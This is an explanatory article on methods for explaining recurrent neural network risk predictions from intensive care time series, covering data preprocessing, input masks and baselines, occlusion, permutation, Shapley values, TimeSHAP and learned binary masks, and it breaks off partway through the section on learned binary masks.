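# Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions on Clinical Time Series with Input Masks

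## What does a recurrent model see in a patient's record, and what would explain its prediction?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers train RNNs on clinical time series (the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments that hospital staff record during a stay) to predict outcomes such as death or sudden deterioration. The network outputs only a probability, so a doctor who sees a 38% risk of death cannot tell whether a falling blood pressure, one laboratory result or a drug order produced it.

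One family of explanation methods changes the input and records how the output changes. If blanking out the last six hours of blood pressure lowers the predicted risk from 38% to 12%, the prediction depended heavily on those hours. An input mask makes this systematic. It is a table of weights that sets how much of each measurement reaches the network. The mask acts on numbers that researchers have prepared from the chart, and that preparation limits what any explanation can show.

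### From the chart to a table

Monitors track heart rate all day, while a laboratory measures lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, only when a doctor orders the test. Researchers put both on one grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each hour. Each cell represents one variable at one hour and is the smallest unit that a mask can mark.

When a patient's record is laid out as a grid of variables and time steps, most cells are empty. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, put 94 variables from five intensive care databases on an hourly grid and found a measurement in only 8.8% to 18.6% of the cells. In one database, heart rate appeared in 18.7 of every 24 hours and lactate about 150 times less often, or roughly one hour in every eight days. The share of filled cells depends on the choice of variables and time steps. In MIMIC-III, a public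 database of de-identified intensive care records from a Boston hospital, Fracarolli and Riezler found 11% of cells filled. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, found about 4% filled in the same database, using 99 variables, many of them drugs and laboratory tests.

A standard recurrent network needs a value for every variable at every time step. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian et al., 2017) introduced a preprocessing method for MIMIC-III that other teams adopted. The method divides each stay into regular intervals and keeps the last measurement of each variable in each interval. Gaps are filled with the previous value (forward filling) or, if there is none, a preset "normal" value. It then standardises each numeric variable by subtracting its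 mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and encodes each categorical variable as several yes-or-no inputs. Each variable also gets a missingness indicator, which is 1 if staff measured the value and 0 if it was filled in. This turns 17 clinical variables into 76 inputs per time step, 17 of which are indicators.

Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) filled the gaps differently in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, which uses 9,855 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. They also filled forward, but before a variable's first measurement they imputed its mean over the training patients. They set missing treatments to zero because they took no entry to mean no treatment. In their example of standardising, heart rate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so a pulse of 130 becomes 1.5 and an imputed mean becomes 0. Rahman,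 Chang and Rubin (2021) point out in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series* that filling a standardised table with zeros is the same as filling it with averages. Without an indicator of which values are missing, a network can't distinguish a patient with an average pulse from one whose pulse nobody took.

In a small example from Che and colleagues, the time steps are uneven because they occur when measurements were taken rather than at fixed intervals. The forward-filled column shows the result of applying the rule above to their numbers.

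| Time | Recorded value | After forward filling | Missingness indicator | Time since previous measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 47 | 47 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 49 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | none | 49 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 | none | 40 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 43 | 43 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3.1 | 55 | 55 | 1 | 0.6 |

Che and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks on different versions of such a table and compared how well they predicted death in MIMIC-III. They used the AUC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Mean imputation reached 0.819 and forward filling 0.825. Adding the indicators and time gaps raised the AUC to 0.838, and their own model, GRU-D, reached 0.853. GRU-D gradually moves a filled-in value from the last measurement towards the variable's average, at a rate it learns for each variable. On a smaller dataset,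 from the 2012 PhysioNet challenge, the extra columns alone did not help (0.816 against 0.820 for mean imputation), though GRU-D still did better, at 0.842. Where the columns do help, it is partly because staff take measurements from sicker patients more often.

### From the table to a risk

Write $x_t$ for the column of inputs at hour $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. The network computes

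$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

with the same function $g$ at every hour. A last layer turns the hidden state into a probability. Everything the network retains from earlier hours has to pass through $h_{t-1}$.

In practice $g$ contains gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current inputs and the previous state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two. Its reset gate controls how much of the old state enters a new candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, and its update gate $z_t$ mixes old and new, entry by entry:

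$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With an update gate of 0.1, an entry keeps nine tenths of its old value; ten such hours later, about 35% of it survives by that route. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory vector beside the hidden state. A forget gate scales down the old memory, an input gate scales the new material going in, and an output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state.

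A recurrent model's weights don't show how important each input is, whereas the weights of a linear risk score might. A blood pressure from hour 3 reaches the prediction at hour 40 only after 37 rounds of gating, and every gate along the way also depends on the other variables.

Models also differ in when they predict. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' in-hospital death task, the model makes one prediction from the first 48 hours of a stay; 13% of the 21,139 stays ended in death. In their decompensation (rapid deterioration) task, it predicts every hour from the fourth hour on whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. That yields 3.4 million predictions, and the correct answer is "yes" for 2% of them. The LSTM that Ho and colleagues trained also gives a new risk of death each hour. A model trained to make one late prediction can still make earlier ones. Che and colleagues trained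 on the prediction at 48 hours and then read off the risk at earlier hours. The AUC was around 0.7 at hour 12 and rose as more data came in.

Hourly predictions take many more scores to explain than a single prediction. With 17 variables, one prediction at hour 48 is based on 816 cells. Hourly predictions from hour 4 to hour 48 are each based on all the cells up to that hour, so giving each cell a score for each prediction would produce nearly 20,000 scores for one patient.

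### Masks, baseline values and attribution matrices

An explanation mask is a matrix $M$ with the same shape as the patient's table and weights between 0 and 1. Applying it gives an altered patient:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\, x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\, b_{t,d}.$$

Here $x_{t,d}$ is the value of variable $d$ at hour $t$, and $b_{t,d}$ is the baseline value that replaces a hidden measurement. A weight of 1 leaves the value unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the baseline. For example, the pulse of 130 is 1.5 when standardised, so with a baseline of 0 and a weight of 0.4 the network receives 0.6, which corresponds to a pulse of 112.

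Zero is a common baseline, and in a standardised table it means the population average. Other options are the last recorded value or a sample from other patients. According to *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time series models, a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state, so the baseline is arbitrary and often dominates the resulting explanation.

The explanation is usually an attribution matrix, a table of the same shape as the input in which each cell holds an importance score. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) defines a cell's score as its contribution to the probability of the class that the model predicts. Signed scores are positive where a cell raised that probability and negative where it lowered it. Many mask methods produce unsigned scores, which give only the size of the effect, so a reassuring blood pressure and an alarming one can get similar scores.

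An importance ranking condenses the matrix into an ordered list of variables. Ho and colleagues, for instance, average each variable's absolute scores over a window of hours and compare the averages. The choice of average can change the ranking. A variable that scores 0.6 in a single hour out of 48 and zero otherwise averages 0.0125, so it ranks below one that scores a steady 0.02.

The literature uses "mask" for different things. Harutyunyan and colleagues call their missingness indicator a binary mask, and Che and colleagues call it masking. This matrix is made before the model and given to the network as input, with a 0 where nobody took a measurement. An explanation mask is made after training, and a 0 in it usually hides a measurement that somebody did take. If an explainer hides a value but leaves its missingness indicator at 1, the network receives an average value labelled as a real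 measurement. Rahman and colleagues use "mask" for a matrix that switches off some of the network's connections so that each variable has its own hidden state.

### A prediction, a model, an illness

An attribution matrix describes one prediction, or a run of predictions, for one patient. Rahman and colleagues call this local importance and distinguish it from global importance, the relation between a variable and the outcome across the whole model. The usual way to get from local to global importance is to average the matrices. Ho and colleagues average theirs over children with a given diagnosis and then over the whole unit.

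*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that averages of this kind, which give each input one flat score, cannot faithfully explain a time series model as a whole. It argues that a faithful global explanation would have to show the structure of influence over time, but leaves building such a method as an open problem. The objection doesn't apply to explanations of single predictions, but it does apply to the population-wide rankings that clinical papers often print, which are best read as summaries of many local explanations.

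An explanation can also be correct about the model but misleading about the illness. Ho and colleagues describe a drug that doctors give only to dying patients, while withdrawing life support. A network trained on such records may learn to treat the drug as a sign of death. An explanation that ranks the drug highest is then correct about the network, but anyone who reads it as a medical claim will conclude that the drug kills. Jang and colleagues make the same distinction about how explanations are tested. If a test hides the highest-scored cells and compares the new predictions with the true outcomes, a model that relied on an accidental pattern may become more accurate, which would make a correct explanation look bad.

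*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For clinical models, plausibility in effect means agreement with medical knowledge. In the drug example, the faithful explanation is implausible. A list headed by lactate and blood pressure would be more convincing to a clinician but would hide the fault, which is why the 2020 paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It tests faithfulness by removing or keeping the top-scored measurements and recording the change in the prediction, and plausibility by checking whether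 high scores fall on values that an established organ-failure scale rates as severe.

### Where recurrent models stand in 2026

Recurrent networks are no longer the default for patient records. Many newer models are transformers, which relate all elements of a sequence through attention weights instead of passing a state from step to step. They often take a list of events (variable, value, time) instead of a filled-in table. When Fracarolli and Riezler compared 14 models at forecasting patients' measurements, a transformer of this kind, STraTS, gave the best forecast for 12% to 40% of variable-hour pairs, depending on the database. The GRU was best for 3% to 14%, and the LSTM for at most 3%.

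Recurrent models hold up better at predicting risk than at forecasting measurements, though. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, trained the recurrent model StageNet and a transformer on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The two models did about equally well at predicting death and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. StageNet predicted length of stay correctly 59% of the time and the transformer 24%, though poor training of the transformer probably explains part of the gap. Papers such as *INTERVenE* (2026) and *LLM4EHR* (2026) still use GRU-D, now ten years old, as a comparison model.

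Research on explanation has moved more slowly than research on prediction. In 2025, Jang and colleagues still ran their main experiments on a single-layer GRU, following the protocol of earlier papers, and reported results for convolutional networks and transformers in an appendix. Much of the evidence about masks therefore comes from small recurrent models.

The methods mostly carry over to newer models. Some only require running the model on an altered patient record and reading the output. Others also need gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, which can be computed for any ordinary neural network. Yeo and colleagues ran three explainers from the recurrent era, Dynamask, FIT and WinIT, on five newer models, none of them a GRU or LSTM. However, most explainers for time series assume a dense, regular table and need ad hoc changes to work on a list of events. An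 explainer can delete an event from a list entirely, which is an advantage over a table, where every cell must contain some value.

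## How do hiding a measurement and Shapley values rank what mattered?

The simplest explanation methods hide one variable at a time and rank the variables by how much the prediction changes. This ranking is hard to interpret when two variables matter mostly in combination or carry the same information. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are the usual way to handle these cases.

### Hiding one variable at a time

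In occlusion, the researcher replaces one variable in a patient's record with a baseline value, either for the whole stay or for a window of hours, and runs the network again. The change in predicted risk is the variable's score for that patient. To rank variables across a population, the researcher averages the size of the change over many patients and sorts the variables by that average.

Another way to score a variable uses the patients' outcomes. The researcher hides the variable for every patient in a test set and measures how far the AUC falls. A variable that changes the predicted risks without making them more accurate scores high on the first method but near zero on this one.

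Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, were early users of occlusion on recurrent models in intensive care. They replaced one input at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1 and recorded the fall in AUC. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had blanked out regions of a picture to see whether the predicted label changed. Their LSTM used six hours of a patient's data from MIMIC-III to predict whether staff would start or stop a treatment in a four-hour window that began six hours later. The data covered 34,148 stays. The treatments were invasive and non-invasive ventilation, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and two kinds of rapid fluid infusion. The inputs included 29 vital signs and laboratory values, as well as topics, groups of words that tend to occur together in the clinical notes.

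For invasive ventilation, the same five laboratory values ranked highest for both starting and stopping: blood pH, sodium, lactate, haemoglobin and potassium. Hiding a single input lowered the AUC by up to 0.12 for starting and up to 0.30 for stopping. For the fluid infusions, four of the five most important inputs were topics from the notes. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the milder treatments leave more to the clinician's discretion, so the notes are more useful for prediction. The meaning of a topic is open to interpretation, however. They describe one that mattered for starting ventilation as an assessment of the patient's consciousness, but the list of its most probable words begins with "pain" and includes two opioid painkillers.

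When the model predicted whether vasopressors would be stopped, hiding any one input lowered its AUC of 0.91 by less than 0.02. Suresh and colleagues think that clinical judgement may play a large part in such decisions, but a model that performs this well must be using something in its inputs. A simpler explanation is that several inputs carry the same information, so the network can do without any one of them.

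Bahadori and Price (2019) encountered redundancy with a different method in *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks*. For an LSTM that predicts death in MIMIC-III, they learned one weight between 0 and 1 for each variable, shared by all patients. The procedure lowers each weight as far as possible without changing the predictions much. The total coma score got a low weight because its components already contain the same information. Mean arterial pressure scored below systolic and diastolic pressure, from which clinicians routinely estimate it. Bahadori and Price also prove that correlated variables share their sensitivity in a simplified linear model. A low score can therefore mean that the network has a substitute for the variable, even if the variable is relevant to the patient's risk.

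### Shuffling a variable between patients

Permutation replaces a variable with the values of another patient instead of a fixed number or noise. Each replacement is then a value that somebody really had, even if it doesn't fit the rest of the record. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, define the importance of variable $j$ as the average increase in the model's loss, a measure of its error:

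$$I_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(X_i^{(j \leftarrow l)})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of patients, $y_i$ is the outcome of patient $i$, and $X_i^{(j \leftarrow l)}$ is that patient's table with row $j$ taken from another patient $l$, the donor. In practice they average over several donors for each patient.

Their method, TIME, also looks for the hours that matter. It swaps whole windows of a variable, because shuffling each hour separately would ignore the correlation between neighbouring hours. It searches for the longest early and late stretches that it can shuffle with almost no effect. In their experiments, each stretch had to account for less than 0.5% of the variable's total importance. The important window is the part between these two stretches. TIME then shuffles the values within that window for the same patient.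 If the loss rises, the model uses the order of the values as well as their level.

Sood and Craven add a significance test that compares the original loss with the loss after many random shuffles. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Because the method runs many tests, they also control the share of false discoveries. They tried TIME on synthetic data, where they knew which variables mattered, and on an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from intensive care data.

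Clinical researchers have used simpler versions for years. *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting* (2018) describes a model for outpatients with a chronic disease. For each variable and time window, the researchers replaced the values with random draws from the same variable and window in the training set, repeated this 20 times, and plotted the relative change in AUC as a heat map. *Relaxed Parameter Sharing* (2019) applied permutation in 12-hour blocks to a recurrent model of intensive care patients. When the model predicted acute respiratory failure, a variable from the Glasgow coma scale was the most important at first, but respiratory rate overtook it later in the stay, a change that a single ranking for the whole stay would have hidden.

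*Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality* (2026), a study of COVID-19 patients, still uses permutation. It treats every variable at every time step as a separate input and shuffles each one 100 times. This gives fine detail but is vulnerable to redundancy in time. If forward filling keeps a laboratory value the same for eight hours, shuffling one of those hours leaves seven copies in place. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, use permutation to compare models between hospitals. They trained the same LSTM design on 40,248 admissions from Boston and on 17,902 from Amsterdam, and measured how the importance of each variable changes when a model moves from one population to the other.

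### Hiding part of a signal

When a network reads a signal such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), its output may also be a curve, so researchers can see how long the output stays worse after a hidden stretch of input. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) built a method called mime for this purpose in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*. In one of their tasks, a network reconstructs a patient's arterial blood pressure curve from ten seconds of ECG and PPG, a pulse signal that a light sensor records at the fingertip. In another, it estimates chest vibrations from the ECG and breathing. In a third, it classifies single heartbeats as healthy or diseased.

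mime replaces a whole signal, or one window of it, with zero or with the dataset's average. For a window, the score is the mean absolute error between the outputs with and without the hidden part. For whole signals, Resta and colleagues report how the network's error against the measured curve grows.

| Blood pressure task, test set | GRU | GRU with convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error with both signals | 17.63 | 17.82 |
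| Error with ECG set to zero | 18.96 | 19.63 |
| Error with PPG set to zero | 20.01 | 18.65 |

The GRU depends more on the PPG, and the GRU with convolutional layers depends more on the ECG, although both learned the same task from the same data. An importance ranking therefore describes one trained network and does not establish which signal contains more information about blood pressure.

In the GRU's validation results, the value used to replace a hidden signal changed which signal ranked as more important, although Resta and colleagues conclude that this value plays a secondary role. With zeros, hiding the ECG did slightly more harm than hiding the PPG (an error of 17.42 against 17.32). With the average, hiding the PPG did clearly more harm (18.05 against 16.97). The GRU with convolutional layers even had a slightly lower validation error without the PPG (14.52 against 14.81), so the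 signal had negative importance by this score.

Hiding a window also affects the output after the window ends. mime cuts the output into short segments and counts those in which the error exceeds a threshold. Hiding 0.2 seconds of the ECG disturbed the GRU's output for 1.5 seconds on average, and hiding a full second disturbed it for about 2.5 seconds. The non-recurrent comparison model, a convolutional autoencoder, stayed below the threshold in both cases. A recurrent network carries the altered hidden state forward, so the error continues after the true signal returns. The measure is noisy, though, and a 0.6-second gap disturbed the GRU for only 0.7 seconds, less than the 0.2-second gap did.

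On the heartbeat task, the GRU was 99.18% accurate. Setting 25 of the 187 time steps to zero lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points, and setting 100 to zero lowered it by 29. The same changes lowered a plain feedforward network's accuracy by 11 and 20 points.

As a check, Resta and colleagues compared mime with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The two methods picked the same window or neighbouring windows as most important in 68% of heartbeats. This is weaker support than it seems, because two random picks would be that close 34% of the time with eight windows per heartbeat and 63% of the time with four. The comparison also used the feedforward network, not a recurrent one.

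### When two variables matter together

Suppose a model predicts a risk of death of 0.10 given no information about a patient, 0.20 given only the heart rate, 0.25 given only the lactate, and 0.60 given both. A fast heart rate or a raised lactate alone is mildly worrying, but together they suggest shock.

Occlusion starts from the full record and hides one value. Without the heart rate, the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.25, so heart rate scores 0.35. Without the lactate, it falls to 0.20, so lactate scores 0.40. These scores add up to 0.75, but the two values together raise the risk by only 0.50. Occlusion counts their joint effect twice. Adding each value alone to the empty record leaves the joint effect out. Heart rate then scores 0.10 and lactate 0.15, which together account for only half of the rise.

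The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the model could learn the values:

| Order | Heart rate adds | Lactate adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first, then lactate | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lactate first, then heart rate | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 |

Redundant variables cause the reverse problem. If either value alone raised the risk to 0.60 and the second added nothing, occlusion would give both a score of zero, while their Shapley values would be 0.25 each. Similar redundancy may explain the tiny effects that Suresh and colleagues found for stopping vasopressors.

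For $N$ variables, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

$S$ is a set of variables already shown to the model, and $f(S)$ is its prediction with all the others hidden. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) writes the Shapley value as a plain average over all orders, as in the table above.

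*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per variable, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's prediction (local accuracy), an absent variable scores zero (missingness), and a variable's score never falls when its contribution to the model rises (consistency).

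These properties make the division consistent, but the scores don't show how the network combined the values. In the example, 0.25 of the risk arises only when both values are present. Shapley values split it equally between the two variables because the rule treats them symmetrically. A doctor who reads "heart rate: 0.225" cannot tell that more than half of that score depends on the lactate.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes Shapley values as dividing up the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. If a patient's predicted risk equals the average, the scores sum to zero, even if several measurements raise the predicted risk and others lower it by the same amount.

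### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

The formula needs a prediction for every subset of variables. With 17 variables, that means 131,072 runs of the network for a single prediction. If each of the 816 cells in a 48-hour table counts as a separate variable, the number of subsets has 246 digits. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, estimates the values from a sample:

1. Draw a random set of variables to keep, called a coalition.
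2. Build an altered patient who has their own values for the variables in the coalition and baseline values for the rest.
3. Run the network on the altered patient and record the risk.
4. After many draws, fit a linear model that predicts the risk from which variables were present. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Step 4 does not treat all coalitions equally. For $m$ variables, a coalition $z$ that keeps $|z|$ of them has the weight

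$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}.$$

With 17 variables, a coalition of one variable weighs about 6,400 times as much as a coalition of eight. Nearly empty coalitions show what a variable does almost alone, and nearly full ones show what it adds to almost everything else. The empty and full coalitions would have infinite weight, so the method instead requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with everything hidden. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) calls this the efficiency constraint.

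In the example, heart rate alone raises the risk by 0.10 and lactate alone by 0.15, so without the constraint the best linear fit would use those numbers. They add up to 0.25, but the constraint requires a total of 0.50. Least squares splits the missing 0.25 equally, adding 0.125 to each, which gives the Shapley values of 0.225 and 0.275.

The regression works well with a limited number of runs. In *An unexpected unity*, it estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders did. The tests covered two decision trees, one using ten variables and the other using three out of a hundred.

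KernelSHAP usually fills in the hidden variables as if they were independent of the visible ones, but in a real patient systolic and diastolic pressure rise and fall together. Some coalitions therefore describe patients who could not exist, and the network's outputs for them affect the scores.

### Shapley rankings in hospital data

Alves, Laender and colleagues (2019) were among the first to track Shapley explanations over an intensive care stay, in *Dynamic Prediction of ICU Mortality Risk Using Domain Adaptation*. They trained a network with convolutional and LSTM layers on data from 4,000 patients in the 2012 PhysioNet challenge.

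Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, compared rankings across three databases. They used seven vital signs and 16 laboratory values from the last 48 hours before death or discharge. A GRU predicted best in all three:

| Database | Patients | Deaths in the unit | AUC, all variables | AUC, vital signs only | AUC, laboratory values only |
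|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 18,353 | 2,592 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| MIMIC-IV | 21,049 | 2,915 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| eICU | 36,283 | 2,896 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Among the laboratory values, platelet count, blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) and glucose were the top three in every database. Creatinine, albumin and potassium were at the bottom. The rankings of vital signs were less consistent across databases. In both MIMIC databases, systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation and heart rate were among the top four. In eICU, respiratory rate came first, while in MIMIC it was second to last.

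Na Pattalung and colleagues describe the rankings as reasonably consistent. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and cover overlapping years, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rankings hold at other hospitals. eICU is a better test because it covers many hospitals, and there a different vital sign ranked as most important. The researchers suspect this is because respiratory rate was measured differently. In MIMIC, nurses checked the hourly rates, while eICU recorded them automatically from bedside monitors up to 20 times an hour, and the study used the hourly median.

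Laboratory values alone predicted poorly, so the stable top three in the laboratory ranking are the leading variables in the weaker part of the model. The ranking also relies on the software's approximation for neural networks, which treats the inputs as independent and the model as linear. Neither assumption holds for a GRU that receives vital signs.

Yun, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Deep Learning to Predict Acute Kidney Injury After Intravenous Contrast*, studied 14,185 patients in Seoul who had a CT scan with a contrast agent, a dye that can damage the kidneys. Only 261 (1.8%) developed kidney injury. The model combined an LSTM for up to 16 earlier measurements of kidney function with a feedforward part for single laboratory results and fixed facts such as age. Its AUC was 0.755. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.726, but the difference was not statistically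 significant.

Serum albumin had the highest SHAP score in the recurrent model. The creatinine measurements ranked second as a series, based on the sum of their scores over time, which Yun and colleagues calculated. Albumin, sodium and protein also ranked high in the random forest and in LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another. The SHAP scores of these two tree-based models had a correlation of 0.78. The only evidence that either model agrees with the recurrent network is the overlap in top variables.

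Albumin and creatinine led the ranking for kidney injury but were near the bottom of the laboratory ranking for death in intensive care. These rankings cover different outcomes and patients, so they don't contradict each other. The Seoul study also defines kidney injury partly by creatinine, so a model that predicts a rise in creatinine would probably use its earlier values.

### Grouping old events in long records

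KernelSHAP was designed for tables with one row of values per case, so researchers must decide how to treat a recurrent network's hidden state, which carries its memory of earlier inputs. In their variant for children's mortality, described in the next section, Ho and colleagues altered only the current hour and left the hidden state unchanged. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that this gives no credit to earlier inputs. Treating the whole hidden state as one extra variable would give the past a single score, without showing which part of it mattered. TimeSHAP instead alters the entire input sequence and lets the network recompute its hidden states.

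To score variables, TimeSHAP hides whole rows of the table, and to score time steps, or events, it hides whole columns. The hidden values become averages from the training data. A long sequence still has too many columns for exact calculation, so the method first groups the old events:

1. Split the sequence into the latest event and everything before it.
2. Treat the two parts as two variables. Only four coalitions exist, so the Shapley values are exact.
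3. Move the split back by one event at a time until the older part scores less than a threshold.
4. Treat that older part as one group with one score, and give each later event its own score.

Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects bank account takeovers, not on patient data. With a threshold of 0.025, grouping cut the median length of 1,000 sequences the model had flagged from 138.5 events to 14. They allowed 32,000 coalitions per explanation, enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly for up to about 15 groups. Grouping raised the share of sequences short enough for this from 10% to 58%.

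Grouping also made the scores somewhat more stable. Over ten runs on the same sequence, the standard deviation of a score averaged 1.71 times its mean without grouping and 0.98 times with it. Scores close to zero inflate this ratio, but a user who runs the method twice on a long record may still get noticeably different scores.

To score individual cells, TimeSHAP keeps a cell separate only if both its variable and its event are important, and merges the rest into larger groups. In an illustration with 10 variables and 60 events, three variables and two events pass the threshold, so the method needs 13 groups instead of 600 cells.

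The grouping is based on the assumption that old events matter little, which is less certain in intensive care. Na Pattalung and colleagues found that the last hours before death had the largest effect, but that vital signs from the earliest hours also mattered. The threshold applies to the total score of the old events, so an alarming hour and a reassuring hour can cancel out and both end up in the group.

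*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applied TimeSHAP to an intensive care model that predicts when patients acquire bacteria resistant to several drugs. Its version, IT-SHAP, handles irregular measurements and explains the prediction at every time step, using only the data up to that step.

### What a population ranking hides

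A variable that matters greatly to a few patients can rank near the bottom for the population. Creatinine was among the three least important laboratory values in all three of Na Pattalung and colleagues' databases. Yet when they explained the prediction for one patient who died, a large rise in creatinine stood out. A clinician who had removed creatinine from the display because of its low rank would have lost that warning sign.

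The average also doesn't show whether a variable raised or lowered a given patient's predicted risk, because rankings usually ignore the sign of the scores. In the Seoul study, albumin was the top variable overall, but for one patient with kidney injury, albumin and calcium lowered the predicted risk and the earlier kidney measurements raised it. If researchers averaged the signed scores instead, opposite effects in different patients would cancel out.

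Ranking different groups of patients together causes a similar problem. In the data Alves and colleagues used, 4.9% of patients in the cardiac surgery unit died, compared with 18.6% in the medical unit, and how often staff measured each variable also differed between the units. A single ranking for all four units would mostly reflect the units with the most patients and the largest effects.

In the bank data, the latest event contributed most to the model's fraud score, at 0.28 on average, and events more than five steps back contributed around zero. But in one sequence that Bento and colleagues examined, the latest event contributed 0.001, and the score came mostly from a change to the account settings four events earlier, which contributed 0.48. Across the dataset, a substantial number of sequences had important events between 5 and 20 steps back. Bento and colleagues plot the full distribution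 of scores for each position, which keeps these cases visible. A bar chart of averages would show around zero at those positions.

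## How do learned binary masks explain a model of death risk in intensive care?

Ho and colleagues' method, Learned Binary Masks (LBM), uses an optimiser to choose which inputs to hide. Occlusion hides a row or window that a researcher chooses, and KernelSHAP hides random combinations. LBM searches a child's whole record for the smallest set of cells whose removal eliminates the predicted risk of death at every hour of the stay. Ho and colleagues also ran a modified KernelSHAP on the same network and patients, so the study shows how closely the two methods' explanations agree.

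### The network and the children

Of the 9,855 stays, 400 (4%) ended in death. Ho and colleagues trained the network, a three-layer LSTM, on 60% of the stays, tuned it on 20%, and kept 2,008 stays, 83 of them fatal, for testing. Every hour the network takes in 398 variables and updates the predicted risk of death. The variables include vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings, drug doses and nurses' observations, such as the child's mood or skin turgor (how quickly pinched skin springs back).

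Twelve hours after admission, the network's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for PIM2 and 0.88 for PRISM III, two standard severity scores for children. The network's AUC kept rising during the stay and approached 1 at the end, when the outcome was near.

### A table of changes

After filling the gaps, Ho and colleagues convert the table of values into a table of changes. In the first hour, each cell gives how far the value is from the training mean, in standard deviations. In every later hour, it gives the change since the hour before. A zero means an average value in the first hour and no recorded change afterwards. Most cells are zero because drug doses and laboratory values stay the same for hours at a time.

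With a mean heart rate of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, rates of 120, 130, 150 and 140 become 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and -0.5. The last two columns below show the heart rates that would give the same table as masking one of the changes.

| Hour | Heart rate | Input to the network | Heart rate if the mask hides hour 3 | Heart rate if the mask hides hour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 100 |
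| 2 | 130 | 0.5 | 130 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | -0.5 | 120 | 120 |

Hiding the rise at hour 3 lowers the heart rate by 20 beats per minute at that hour and every later hour until the child leaves the unit. In an ordinary table of values, hiding the value at hour 3 would not change the value at hour 4.

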